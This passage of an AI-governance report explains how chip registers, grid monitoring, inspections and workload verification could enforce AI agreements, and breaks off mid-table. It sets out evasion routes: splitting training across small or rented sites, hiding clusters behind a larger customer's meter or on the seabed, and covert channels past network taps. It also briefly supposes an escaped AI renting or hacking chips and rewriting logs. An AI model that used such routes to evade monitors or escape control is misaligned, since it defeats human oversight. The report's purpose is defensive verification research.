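A developer that reports how it uses its compute can still leave out chips nobody else knows about, so outsiders need their own count. Chips are easier to track than algorithms and weights, which people can copy and hide with little effort. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and frontier AI needs many thousands of them. A full count would limit how much research a developer could run in secret. It would help less against an AI acting on its own, which would probably rent or break into registered chips rather than buy new ones. Outsiders could use the count to work out where such an AI might be running, but they couldn't tell from it whether the AI was there.

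Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do the calculations, and dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that high-bandwidth memory. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that with so few suppliers, monitors could track every new AI chip, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

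Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to looking for data centres, partly because developers are learning to split one training run across many sites. Several modest buildings could then do the work of one large one.

### From the factory to the data centre

AI chips are easiest to count before they leave the factory. Each finished chip needs a known amount of high-bandwidth memory, so an auditor could compare the memory makers' deliveries with the packaging plants' output and notice if someone under-reported. Once a chip passes its final tests, the chipmaker can enter its serial number in a register.

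The chip then usually goes to a company that builds servers, and from there to a cloud company, a reseller or a data centre. Each sale makes it harder to track. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers exploit these later sales to get around the rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes the two largest alleged cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, which sent servers on to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may not all have gone to China.

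Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. The estimate combines two methods. The first, which gives a median of 530,000, adds up the known cases, discounts them for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and scales the result up for undetected smuggling. The second, which gives a median of 700,000, multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each one sells. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that prosecutors and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling.

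Customs records offer a further check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

### How many chips have a known owner

Public information already links most of the world's AI compute to an owner. Of an estimated 20.2 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million (78%) to a named company. Buyers in China held another 1.12 million, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI also found that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two thirds of the total.

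These figures come from sales data, company statements and analysts' reports, not from serial numbers. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated the total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The data do not show which country a chip is in or who uses it. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Either could double its compute without changing the ownership figures, so a register meant to show one developer pulling ahead would have to list who rents chips as well as who owns them.

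Plan A estimates that two cooperating governments could find 98.5% of chips, assuming they had access to the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The other 1.5% of today's stock would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate for chips already smuggled into China. If the Chinese government wanted to hide chips from American inspectors, smuggled ones would be an obvious choice, because the sales records list buyers elsewhere. These chips will make up a smaller share of the world's stock as it grows.

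### Registering chips and gathering them together

A register replaces such estimates with declarations that inspectors can check. Under the MIRI draft agreement, each country would have 120 days to report the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of all chips in clusters above the 16-H100 limit, and would update this information at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that owners could not falsely report working chips as broken.

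Sixteen H100s need about a week for a training run of 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to require approval. The same chips would need about two years for a run of 10^24 FLOP, the most the draft would allow anyone. Two looser proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would start licensing at 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s. A higher threshold means fewer sites to inspect but leaves more compute outside the register.

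Under MIRI's original threshold, someone could spread a training run over thousands of small clusters, each below the limit, and deny that the clusters were working together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a second limit of 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. For example, the larger version of the A100, Nvidia's previous generation, has as much memory as an H100 but about a third of the computing power, so an evader could keep 50 of them together under the old rule but only 16 under the new one. In MIRI's simulations, the change nearly doubled the cost of a secret frontier training run and required five times as many sites. An evader would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one.

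These limits are designed to restrict training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 GB, so an unregistered cluster could still run a copy. An AI that had escaped its developer could keep running on such clusters, though it would need a great many of them to do research at the pace of a large company.

Under the MIRI draft, large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors should be able to reach any registered cluster from an international airport within about 12 hours. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but might not be able to sign the agreement. It already accepts international nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation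 Treaty, and Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent.

Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would jointly control new chips, starting at the factory. They would order chip companies to supply only licensed customers, and auditors in the factories would check where every new chip went.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras right away. Scher and Thiergart also describe a method that needs fewer visits, based on how quickly a chip answers a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance *d* from the server has an upper bound:

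*d* ≤ *c*(*T* − *p*) / 2

Here *T* is the time between sending the number and receiving the answer, *p* is the shortest time in which the chip could produce its signature, and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. If *T* − *p* is one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably less than 100 km away, but an owner with a radio link could place it nearer the 150 km limit.

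An owner can delay a chip's answer but can't make it travel faster than light, so the test can prove that a chip is close to a server but not that it is far away. Suppose the register lists a chip in Singapore and somebody has moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Its answer to a server in Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds, so a rule that requires an answer within 5 milliseconds would expose the move. Each extra millisecond of ordinary network delay makes a correctly registered chip look 150 km farther away, so the servers have to be fairly close to the chips.

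The method fails if someone extracts the private key, because another device near the server could then respond in the chip's place. Chips that are switched off do not respond, so monitors would have to treat a missing response as a reason to inspect. A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it, and under current American rules, Chinese companies can generally rent chips in other countries.

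An expiring licence would go further than a location check. The chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would stop the chip from working unless the owner regularly installed a new licence from a regulator. A smuggled chip would shut down when its last licence ran out. A firmware update might add this feature to some chips already in use, but Scher and colleagues note that owners could skip the update if nobody had located their chips.

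| Tool | Works on chips already sold? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Partly, if the records survive | Resale breaks the trail |
| Register with inspections | Yes | Owners may not declare everything |
| Location by signal delay | Only with an added secure processor | Stolen keys |
| Expiring licences | Perhaps, through a firmware update | Owners may refuse the update |
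| Gathering chips into monitored sites | Yes | Needs space, time and physical access |

Scher and colleagues expect that built-in controls able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They think fitting such controls to existing chips could take one to two years if monitors already knew where the chips were. Physical registers would therefore have to come first.

### American law and Chinese production

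The United States may soon require location checks on the chips it exports. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism that shows whether anyone has diverted exported chips. The department could choose inspections, statements from companies or location signals. Rehman objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, which might give owners time to move chips before a visit.

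The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, as saying that Nvidia representatives had told him the company could do the tracking.

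*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. One would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December and that the House could vote on it within days.

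The Chip Security Act targets smuggling and does little to reveal whether one AI is pulling decisively ahead, because it covers chips in foreign countries, not those that American developers use at home. It is also a poor start for joint monitoring with China, which has denounced the export measures, as *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports.

The United States cannot use its laws to track the chips China makes for itself. Huawei designs AI chips and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can produce them, though a shortage of high-bandwidth memory probably limits how many they can finish. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. As Chinese production grows, the records of Nvidia and TSMC will cover a smaller share of the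 world's compute, and outsiders will need access to Chinese factories to count every chip.

### When fewer chips are enough

Better algorithms could make this tracking less useful. They reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so the registration threshold has to fall just as fast. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 H100s match roughly 50 to 160 PCs. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a single PC could do as much as 16 H100s do today in about three and a half to four and a half years. At the slower rate of 1.9 times a year that Patel and Han's experiments imply, it would take six to eight years. A register of home computers would be hard to run and very intrusive.

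A runaway, however, takes far more compute than a first dangerous model. To pull ahead, a project must run many AI researchers and their experiments faster than its rivals do. If better algorithms spread to everyone and make each chip ten times as useful, a project with 1.5% of the world's chips still has 1.5% of the world's effective compute. Older chips and consumer chips make little difference unless someone can gather and connect enormous numbers of them.

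This reply works best if the monitored projects keep advancing, as they do in Plan A. Under a halt like MIRI's, they stop advancing, and Scher and colleagues argue that the danger then depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share. The 300,000 H100-equivalents that a 98.5% count could miss are about half of what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. If they were gathered in one place and run at half their rated speed, they could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about two hours. A count accurate enough to stop a secret project from overtaking everyone else could therefore be far too inaccurate to enforce MIRI's training limit.

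The reply also depends on how far AI research is limited by compute. If AI researchers can make up for missing chips with better ideas, as Forethought thinks they largely could in the early stages of an intelligence explosion, they could make more progress with a small hidden stock. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that counting chips will eventually fail. Once a computer of the size a university might own can train a dangerous AI, anyone could hide a few of them, and countries that distrust each other could not verify any agreement. The plan is therefore meant to be finished within a decade or two, before that happens.

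## Finding hidden data centres

Chips missing from a register still need a building, electricity, cooling and people to look after them, and each of these leaves traces. This section is about a company or government that hides chips to develop AI in secret. Searching for these traces could also find chips that people had installed for an AI acting on its own, but not an AI running on rented or stolen machines.

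### What gives a data centre away

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW, as much as 8,000 American homes, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. The computers fit in about 2,000 square metres, but removing the heat takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building surrounded by them stands out in satellite images. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like those on 43% of commercial buildings.

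Satellites can reliably find data centres above roughly 10 MW, but this limit comes from a single test, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody in the test was trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined owner might conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult.

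Building a data centre leaves records as well as visible traces. Epoch AI used building permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities that house 15% of the world's AI chips, and it looked only for large ones. The table compares the main signs of a data centre.

| Sign | Smallest site it can reveal | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment in satellite images | About 10,000 H100-equivalents | Underground sites, or industrial buildings with similar equipment |
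| The same equipment seen from aircraft | Little smaller, despite the finer detail | A state that closes its airspace |
| Size of the power draw | About 10,000, with help from other evidence | Private generators |
| Daily pattern of the power draw | Perhaps 16, on a site's own meter | Sharing a larger customer's meter |
| Chip purchases | No fixed limit | Resale and smuggling; records may lead to an owner but no address |
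| Staff and informants | No fixed limit | Small teams |
| Internet traffic | None reliably | Encryption and irregular timing |
| Vibration and noise | Unknown | Damping; sensors must already be close by |

Informants become less useful as sites shrink, because fewer people know about each one. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance each year of telling the authorities. A secret shared by 200 people would then have about a 2% chance of lasting two years, and one shared by 20 people would have about a 67% chance. A government can also deter informants by threatening its staff in ways that a company cannot.

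### Why small sites are the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks for monitors: keeping the chips in known facilities from doing forbidden work, making sure that new chips go to such facilities, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They ask how hard each task becomes as algorithms improve and a violation takes less compute.

Known data centres stay manageable because inspectors can check each chip and, if still in doubt, cut the power to the whole building. New chips are manageable too, since only a handful of factories make them. A secret chip factory might become possible once cruder chips are good enough, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

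As data centres get smaller, finding hidden chips is the first monitoring task to fail, because smaller sites are less distinctive and there are far more places to look. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, not counting millions of ordinary businesses with similar power needs. If monitors track all new chips, they need to search only once, when the agreement begins. The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared nevertheless pay more attention to known facilities than to hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten do not conclude that researchers should concentrate on detection, since progress may be easier on the other tasks.

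### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also split training across smaller sites. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections inside one building. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing a compressed summary of the changes, so an ordinary internet connection is enough. The sites then average these summaries, update their copies and continue training.

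With this method, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging many of them wastes some of the computation. Each site also has to hold a whole copy in its chips' memory, unless several sites split one copy over a slow connection. This limits the model's size, so a large run has to train a small model on far more data than is efficient.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulated these losses for sites of at most 16 H100-equivalents with 100-megabit connections. The last column of the table gives the compute that would produce an equally good model in one well-run data centre.

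| Training compute (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Breaking the MIRI draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP this way would be cheap, but reaching the frontier would be expensive. Between the second row and the last, the cost rises more than a hundredfold but the equivalent compute only about threefold. Rahman considers the last column too pessimistic for only moderately overtrained models, since developers often prefer a smaller model that is cheaper to run. The figures for large runs are also extrapolations, because the biggest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and the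 experiments behind the main efficiency estimates involved at most 16 copies.

Rahman gives such a project up to two years. A longer run would lose to one that started later with better chips, better algorithms and more money. The longest run worth starting lasts

*T* = 1 / (*g*_H + *g*_S + *g*_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware value for money, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates *T* is about four and a half months. Under a treaty that slowed all three to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, it would be about 740 days.

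Monitoring network traffic would achieve little. The sites need less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average American household's connection speed, and they can vary the timing of their encrypted traffic without slowing the training. Rahman expects more from tracking chips, limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, ordinary intelligence work and rewarding whistleblowers. Chip tracking is especially useful against a distributed run, which needs more chips because it is less efficient.

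A developer might also rent its sites, dividing a training run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. It also warns that distributed training could make frontier runs physically undetectable within a decade, though a later study of electricity data gives some reason to doubt this.

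### Searching the electricity grid

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, asked whether American grid data could reveal a site with only 16 H100s. A server with eight of these chips is rated at 10.2 kW and in practice uses about 80% of that, so two servers draw about 16 kW. Cooling adds roughly 60%, for a total of about 26 kW. The average American home uses 1.2 kW, so a house with such a site would stand out by using about twenty times as much as its neighbours. That would leave about 21 million commercial and industrial meters where a site could be harder to spot.

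Inspectors can rule out most of these too. Only about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kW on average. They also draw power unevenly, since most businesses close at night. The load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak load, is typically about 0.5 for a business and close to 1 for an AI site that trains around the clock. Among buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, Parshall found a typical monthly load factor above 0.9 in only 6 of 796 measured buildings, and in almost none of the buildings in a national model. Even if the measured share applied to all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have only about 7,000 to check. An owner could imitate a normal business by training only during the day, but would need twice as many chips to do the same work.

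Parshall's evidence suggests that few buildings have a load as flat as a data centre's, which is more encouraging than earlier assessments. In May, Rahman wrote that small sites would be undetectable by thermal and electrical means, and Koopmanschap and Barten thought a 100 kW load would go unnoticed among businesses with refrigeration or telephone equipment. However, the measured buildings were mostly on campuses, so the sample may include too few cold stores and telephone exchanges.

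Utilities already find loads smaller than a data centre's. Sacramento's utility flagged homes that drew more than 3.8 kW on average and gave the addresses to police looking for cannabis growers. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year, which Parshall estimates took some 4,000 sites drawing 20–40 kW each. The province's utility says its smart-meter programme cut the theft by more than 80%. Almost all such cases involved stolen power or a business run on a household account, which gave the utility its own reason to look. If an AI data centre had a commercial account and its bills were paid, the utility would look for it only if a regulator asked.

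A ban on computing does not guarantee that it stops. China outlawed cryptocurrency mining in 2021, and its share of the world's Bitcoin computing fell to almost nothing in August. By September it had risen to 22%, which researchers at Cambridge took as a sign of extensive underground mining.

### Hiding behind a larger customer

A more careful operator would put the chips inside a factory or hospital and share its meter. Parshall assumes that an AI site goes unnoticed if the host's average load is at least five times the site's. For 16 chips, the host must draw about 128 kW or more, and the United States has roughly 235,000 such hosts. A site with 2,048 chips draws 3.3 MW and has fewer than a thousand possible hosts. To complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in two years, a single site would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW. Only around fifty industrial plants could hide it, and satellites might find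 it anyway.

Faster measurements might expose some of these sites. Training makes power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm, every 10 to 16 seconds in the jobs Parshall studied. When Parshall added this rhythm to real recordings from a university campus, a detector could usually find a 16-chip site connected to one of the three wires of a power line. A site that spread its load evenly over all three was much harder to find. False alarms are a bigger obstacle, because the detector's threshold allowed about one a day on each line, which would add up to six million a month across the country's 200,000 local lines. For now, inspectors would have to visit hosts in person.

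### How many sites to inspect

They do not have to visit all of them. Suppose that *k* of *N* candidate sites contain hidden chips and that inspectors choose sites at random. One visit misses with probability 1 − *k*/*N*, so *n* visits all miss with probability

(1 − *k*/*N*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*nk*/*N*).

For a 95% chance of finding at least one site, this has to fall to 0.05. That happens when *nk*/*N* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

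*n* ≈ 3*N*/*k*.

Parshall estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need 131 sites of 16 chips each. With 235,000 possible hosts, the rule gives 3 × 235,000 / 131, or about 5,400 inspections, which is 2,700 a year over a two-year run. Parshall's exact calculation, in which inspectors never visit the same host twice, gives 2,649 a year. For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency does about 30,000 inspections a year.

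| Training compute (FLOP) | 16-chip sites | 128-chip sites | 2,048-chip sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 sites: 24,112 inspections a year | 2 sites: 8,239 | 1 site: 329 |
| 10^26 | 131 sites: 2,649 | 18 sites: 1,627 | 1 site: 329 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 sites: 267 | 174 sites: 181 | 12 sites: 77 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because finding one site can expose the whole network. Splitting a run across smaller sites increases the number of places that could host it, but also the number of sites inspectors could find. A run would also be easier to catch if distributed training is less efficient than Parshall assumes, because it would need more sites. Rahman's simulation needed 4,706 sites for 10^26 FLOP, compared with Parshall's 131, because it assumed slower connections and a harsher penalty for averaging many copies of the model. If a run used 4,706 sites, about 150 inspections over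 the two years would be enough.

A faster run doesn't change how many visits inspectors need to make per year. A project that wants to finish in six months instead of two years needs about four times as many sites, so inspectors need a quarter as many visits but have a quarter of the time to make them.

These figures assume that inspectors find the chips every time they visit a host that is hiding them. If they miss the chips half the time, they need twice as many visits. The figures also assume, optimistically, that any host less than five times the size of the AI site would be detected. Parshall tested a crude screen that flagged meters whose monthly use rose by at least 20% for six months, and it missed 17–26% of the sites it should have flagged. Allowing for those misses multiplies the number of inspections by 1.9. With both corrections, catching the 10^26 run would take about 10,000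 inspections a year, which is still feasible. If inspectors did not know the size of the sites, they would have to search for all sizes at once, and the uncorrected figure would rise from 2,649 to 6,748.

Random inspection works badly against small runs. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only two 16-chip sites. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to visit 78% of all hosts, or about 91,000 a year. Like a chip count, random inspection could not enforce a limit as low as MIRI's.

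Hidden sites also need repairs. Parshall expects each 16-chip site to need about one technician visit a year, so 131 sites would keep one or two people busy. Electricians, internet providers and the hosts' own staff might notice the equipment too. Scattering the sites across the country makes the power use at each one less conspicuous, but it means more people know about them.

### When the risk of discovery deters

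Inspections can also prevent a secret project from starting. Let *P* be the chance of being caught. A developer that weighs only costs and benefits will hold back if

*P* × penalty > (1 − *P*) × gain.

If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty has to be larger than the gain to deter a developer. At 95% it only has to be more than a nineteenth of the gain, and at 99% more than a ninety-ninth. Raising the chance of detection from 95% to 99% takes only about 1.4 times as many inspections, so it can be easier than threatening a much harsher penalty. Deterrence depends on how likely the developer thinks detection is, so inspectors gain from publicising their successes.

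Fines and prison sentences may deter a company that wants a commercial lead. They would be less likely to deter a government that expects a decisive strategic advantage, because its gain could be larger than any penalty others could credibly threaten. Detecting such a government's project is useful mainly if others can still stop it. The 95% in these calculations is the chance of discovery before the run ends, and a discovery in the last month might leave too little time to stop it.

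Parshall's method also depends on trustworthy meter readings and free access to buildings. The American government could use it against a secret project on its own territory. But a government that runs such a project can falsify the readings or delay the inspectors. It can also build private power plants, which the study leaves out.

### Data centres under the sea

A government could also hide a data centre where inspectors cannot easily reach it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a government could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Such a cluster would need 150–200 MW. Undersea cables already carry more than that, and seawater provides cheap cooling.

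Repairs are the main obstacle to hiding an AI data centre on the seabed. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land. But those servers contained no AI chips, and nobody could repair them until a ship raised the whole capsule. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted training about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Many faults require somebody to clean or reconnect an optical cable, and sealing the servers in a capsule does not prevent those faults. A government could install spare equipment and route around the failures, but this would be expensive and cause long delays.

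Once the cluster was running, it would be hard to detect. A current of only 0.17 metres per second through a section of water 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep would carry away 200 MW of heat while warming by 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation. In a calm lake the water might warm by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, so an operator would avoid lakes and sheltered bays. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 Hz, but a floating microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 km to pick this up, probably inside the country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies.

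Building the cluster would be much more conspicuous. It would need 75 to 100 large pressure-resistant capsules, and only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar skills. About 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. Monitors could follow these ships by their radio transponders and use radar satellites to find any ship that switched its transponder off. Tracking ships would miss construction finished before monitoring began, although later maintenance trips might still reveal the site.

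Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would find it easier to hide chips in a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians and deliveries attract little attention. Sensors could pick up vibrations from a mine's cooling equipment, but investigators would need a reason to suspect that mine before placing sensors nearby.

### How much compute could stay hidden

Plan A gives the best-developed estimate of how much compute a government could hide. Its forecasters estimate that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence (80% interval), if it began diverting chips a year before an agreement and both sides acted competently. The outline's figure of 1.5% is slightly above this range. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, without subtracting any that later searches might find. Plan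 A's scenario assumes a smaller secret project, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of 200 million worldwide. That is fewer than Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

Scattering the chips would make them easier to find. In groups of 16, they would occupy 31,250 sites. If those sites were spread among 235,000 possible hosts, the number in the United States, inspectors would need only 23 random inspections under the sampling rule. A government trying to hide the chips would do better to put them in a few large underground or disguised sites and restrict where foreign inspectors could go. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's proposal, one participant noted that the American and Chinese governments could probably build secret projects with more compute and knowledge than outsiders could.

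*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the hidden project would need more than a decade to overtake the monitored ones, and a rough calculation shows why this is possible. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents do AI research, so the monitored projects have 200 times as much research compute as the hidden one. If progress rises only with the square root of research compute, an assumption that favours the smaller side, the hidden project would move about 14 times more slowly. It would then need about 14 years to match one year of unrestricted progress at the frontier. With 1.5 million H100-equivalents, it would need about eight years.

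Plan A slows and later pauses the monitored projects, so a hidden project could catch up with them. It would catch up sooner if it obtained their algorithms. Plan A therefore favours letting compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress, because a secret project can copy algorithms but not chips.

The estimate also depends on when the agreement begins. The AI Futures Project's forecasters consider secret projects much more worrying if monitoring starts deep into an intelligence explosion. By then, 500,000 hidden chips could already be running AIs that do AI research themselves. In the scenario, monitoring begins about a year before AI can take over the programming in AI research, and the forecasters would prefer to start earlier.

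## Checking what declared chips are being used for

Plan A estimates that more than 98% of the world's AI chips would be in data centres that both governments know about. A developer could still cheat by secretly training a stronger model on chips it had declared for answering customers' questions. Both kinds of work run on the same hardware, and an inspector walking through the building cannot tell them apart.

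One party, the verifier, wants to check that another party, the prover, is using its chips for permitted inference and not for secret training. The verifier could look at everything the chips do, but that would give a rival the prover's weights, algorithms and customer conversations. Workload verification tries to check how the chips are used without revealing these secrets.

Plan A estimates that hidden chips could make up as little as 0.1% of the world's compute, which gives a rough target for how good the checks must be. If checks make training on declared chips a thousand times slower, all of those chips together add no more to a secret training run than 0.1% of them would without checks. Slowing training on declared chips further would achieve little, because the hidden chips would then be the larger danger.

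### From network tap to verdict

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by MIRI researcher Cankaya, describes a complete checking system as a draft for other experts to criticize. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the prover and verifier are rival states with the best hackers in the world, each working with its own companies.

Neither state would trust a chip that the other had made, even after inspecting it. Researchers have built a hardware backdoor by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In Cankaya's design, each side therefore relies on its own computers, and the only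 parts that both sides have to trust contain no logic. One such part is a fibre splitter, in which fused strands of glass copy a light signal into two fibres. Either side can examine the splitter under a microscope.

For inference, the prover's chips are grouped into closed units of a few hundred, enough to run a large model. All traffic in and out of a unit passes through a fibre link, where a network tap copies it and computes hashes, which are short strings calculated from the data. Nobody can recover the data from its hash or feasibly find different data with the same hash, so a prover that has handed over the hash cannot later substitute more innocent data.

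The tap sends only the hashes out of the building. A splitter sends a copy of this output back to the prover, which recomputes the hashes to check that the tap has sent nothing else. The prover keeps the original data and a list of what each stretch of traffic was, such as the answer to a particular prompt.

Days or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover must feed the matching data into a sealed room in its own data centre. The room contains at least three small computer clusters: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, runs the declared model again on the recorded input and compares the result with the recorded output. Ordinary AI chips that nobody trusts can do the heavy calculation as long as a small trusted computer hides the recorded output from them, because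 even a tampered chip can then pass only by doing the calculation.

The clusters then check that the job met the agreed rules, meaning that it was inference, the model was on an approved list and the use was allowed. If all three clusters produce the same result, that result leaves the room in a format the parties fixed beforehand, which may be just a list of the hashes that passed. If the results differ, nothing leaves. Even this could leak information, because the verifier could make its cluster's result differ on purpose, signalling one bit each time. The parties would therefore limit how many unexplained faults they tolerate.

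Missing data, or data that does not match its hash, counts as a failed check. A recomputed output that differs from the record is harder to interpret because cheating, a mistake in the record or a cosmic ray could have caused the difference, so the parties need to agree in advance how to investigate.

These taps could also help against an AI acting on its own inside a monitored data centre. An AI that controlled the servers might rewrite the developer's log, but the tap would have fixed circuits and no software to take over, and the verifier would already hold the hashes. Any of the AI's traffic that didn't match a declared job would stand out.

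Chips might also bypass the tap by communicating through radio waves, sound or the power lines. Cankaya thinks stopping this completely is unrealistic and proposes using enclosures, filters and jamming to keep the rate below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, sending out a terabyte would take about 250 years.

### Limiting traffic between racks

Simpler measures could slow training without any recomputation. Inference needs far less communication than training, because a single rack (a cabinet of closely connected chips) can usually hold a whole copy of the model and answer prompts by itself. Plan A would therefore remove the backend network, the fast connections that carry updates between racks, and leave only the frontend network, which carries prompts and answers.

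The frontend network is fast enough to carry updates too, so it would need a speed limit. A rack that serves text probably sends and receives only a few megabytes per second, so a limit of 10 MB/s would hardly affect it.

Suppose a developer nevertheless tries to train a model with a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a full update is one terabyte, and sending it takes

10^12 bytes / 10^7 bytes per second = 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours.

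If the chips need ten seconds to compute each update, training becomes about 10,000 times slower. But the developer could use the low-communication methods that make it possible to split training across sites. For the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B, the developers compressed updates 146-fold, compared with four bytes per weight, and exchanged them only every 30 steps. Applied to a trillion weights, this gives a very different result:

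| | Data per exchange | Time to send | Computing between exchanges | Slowdown |
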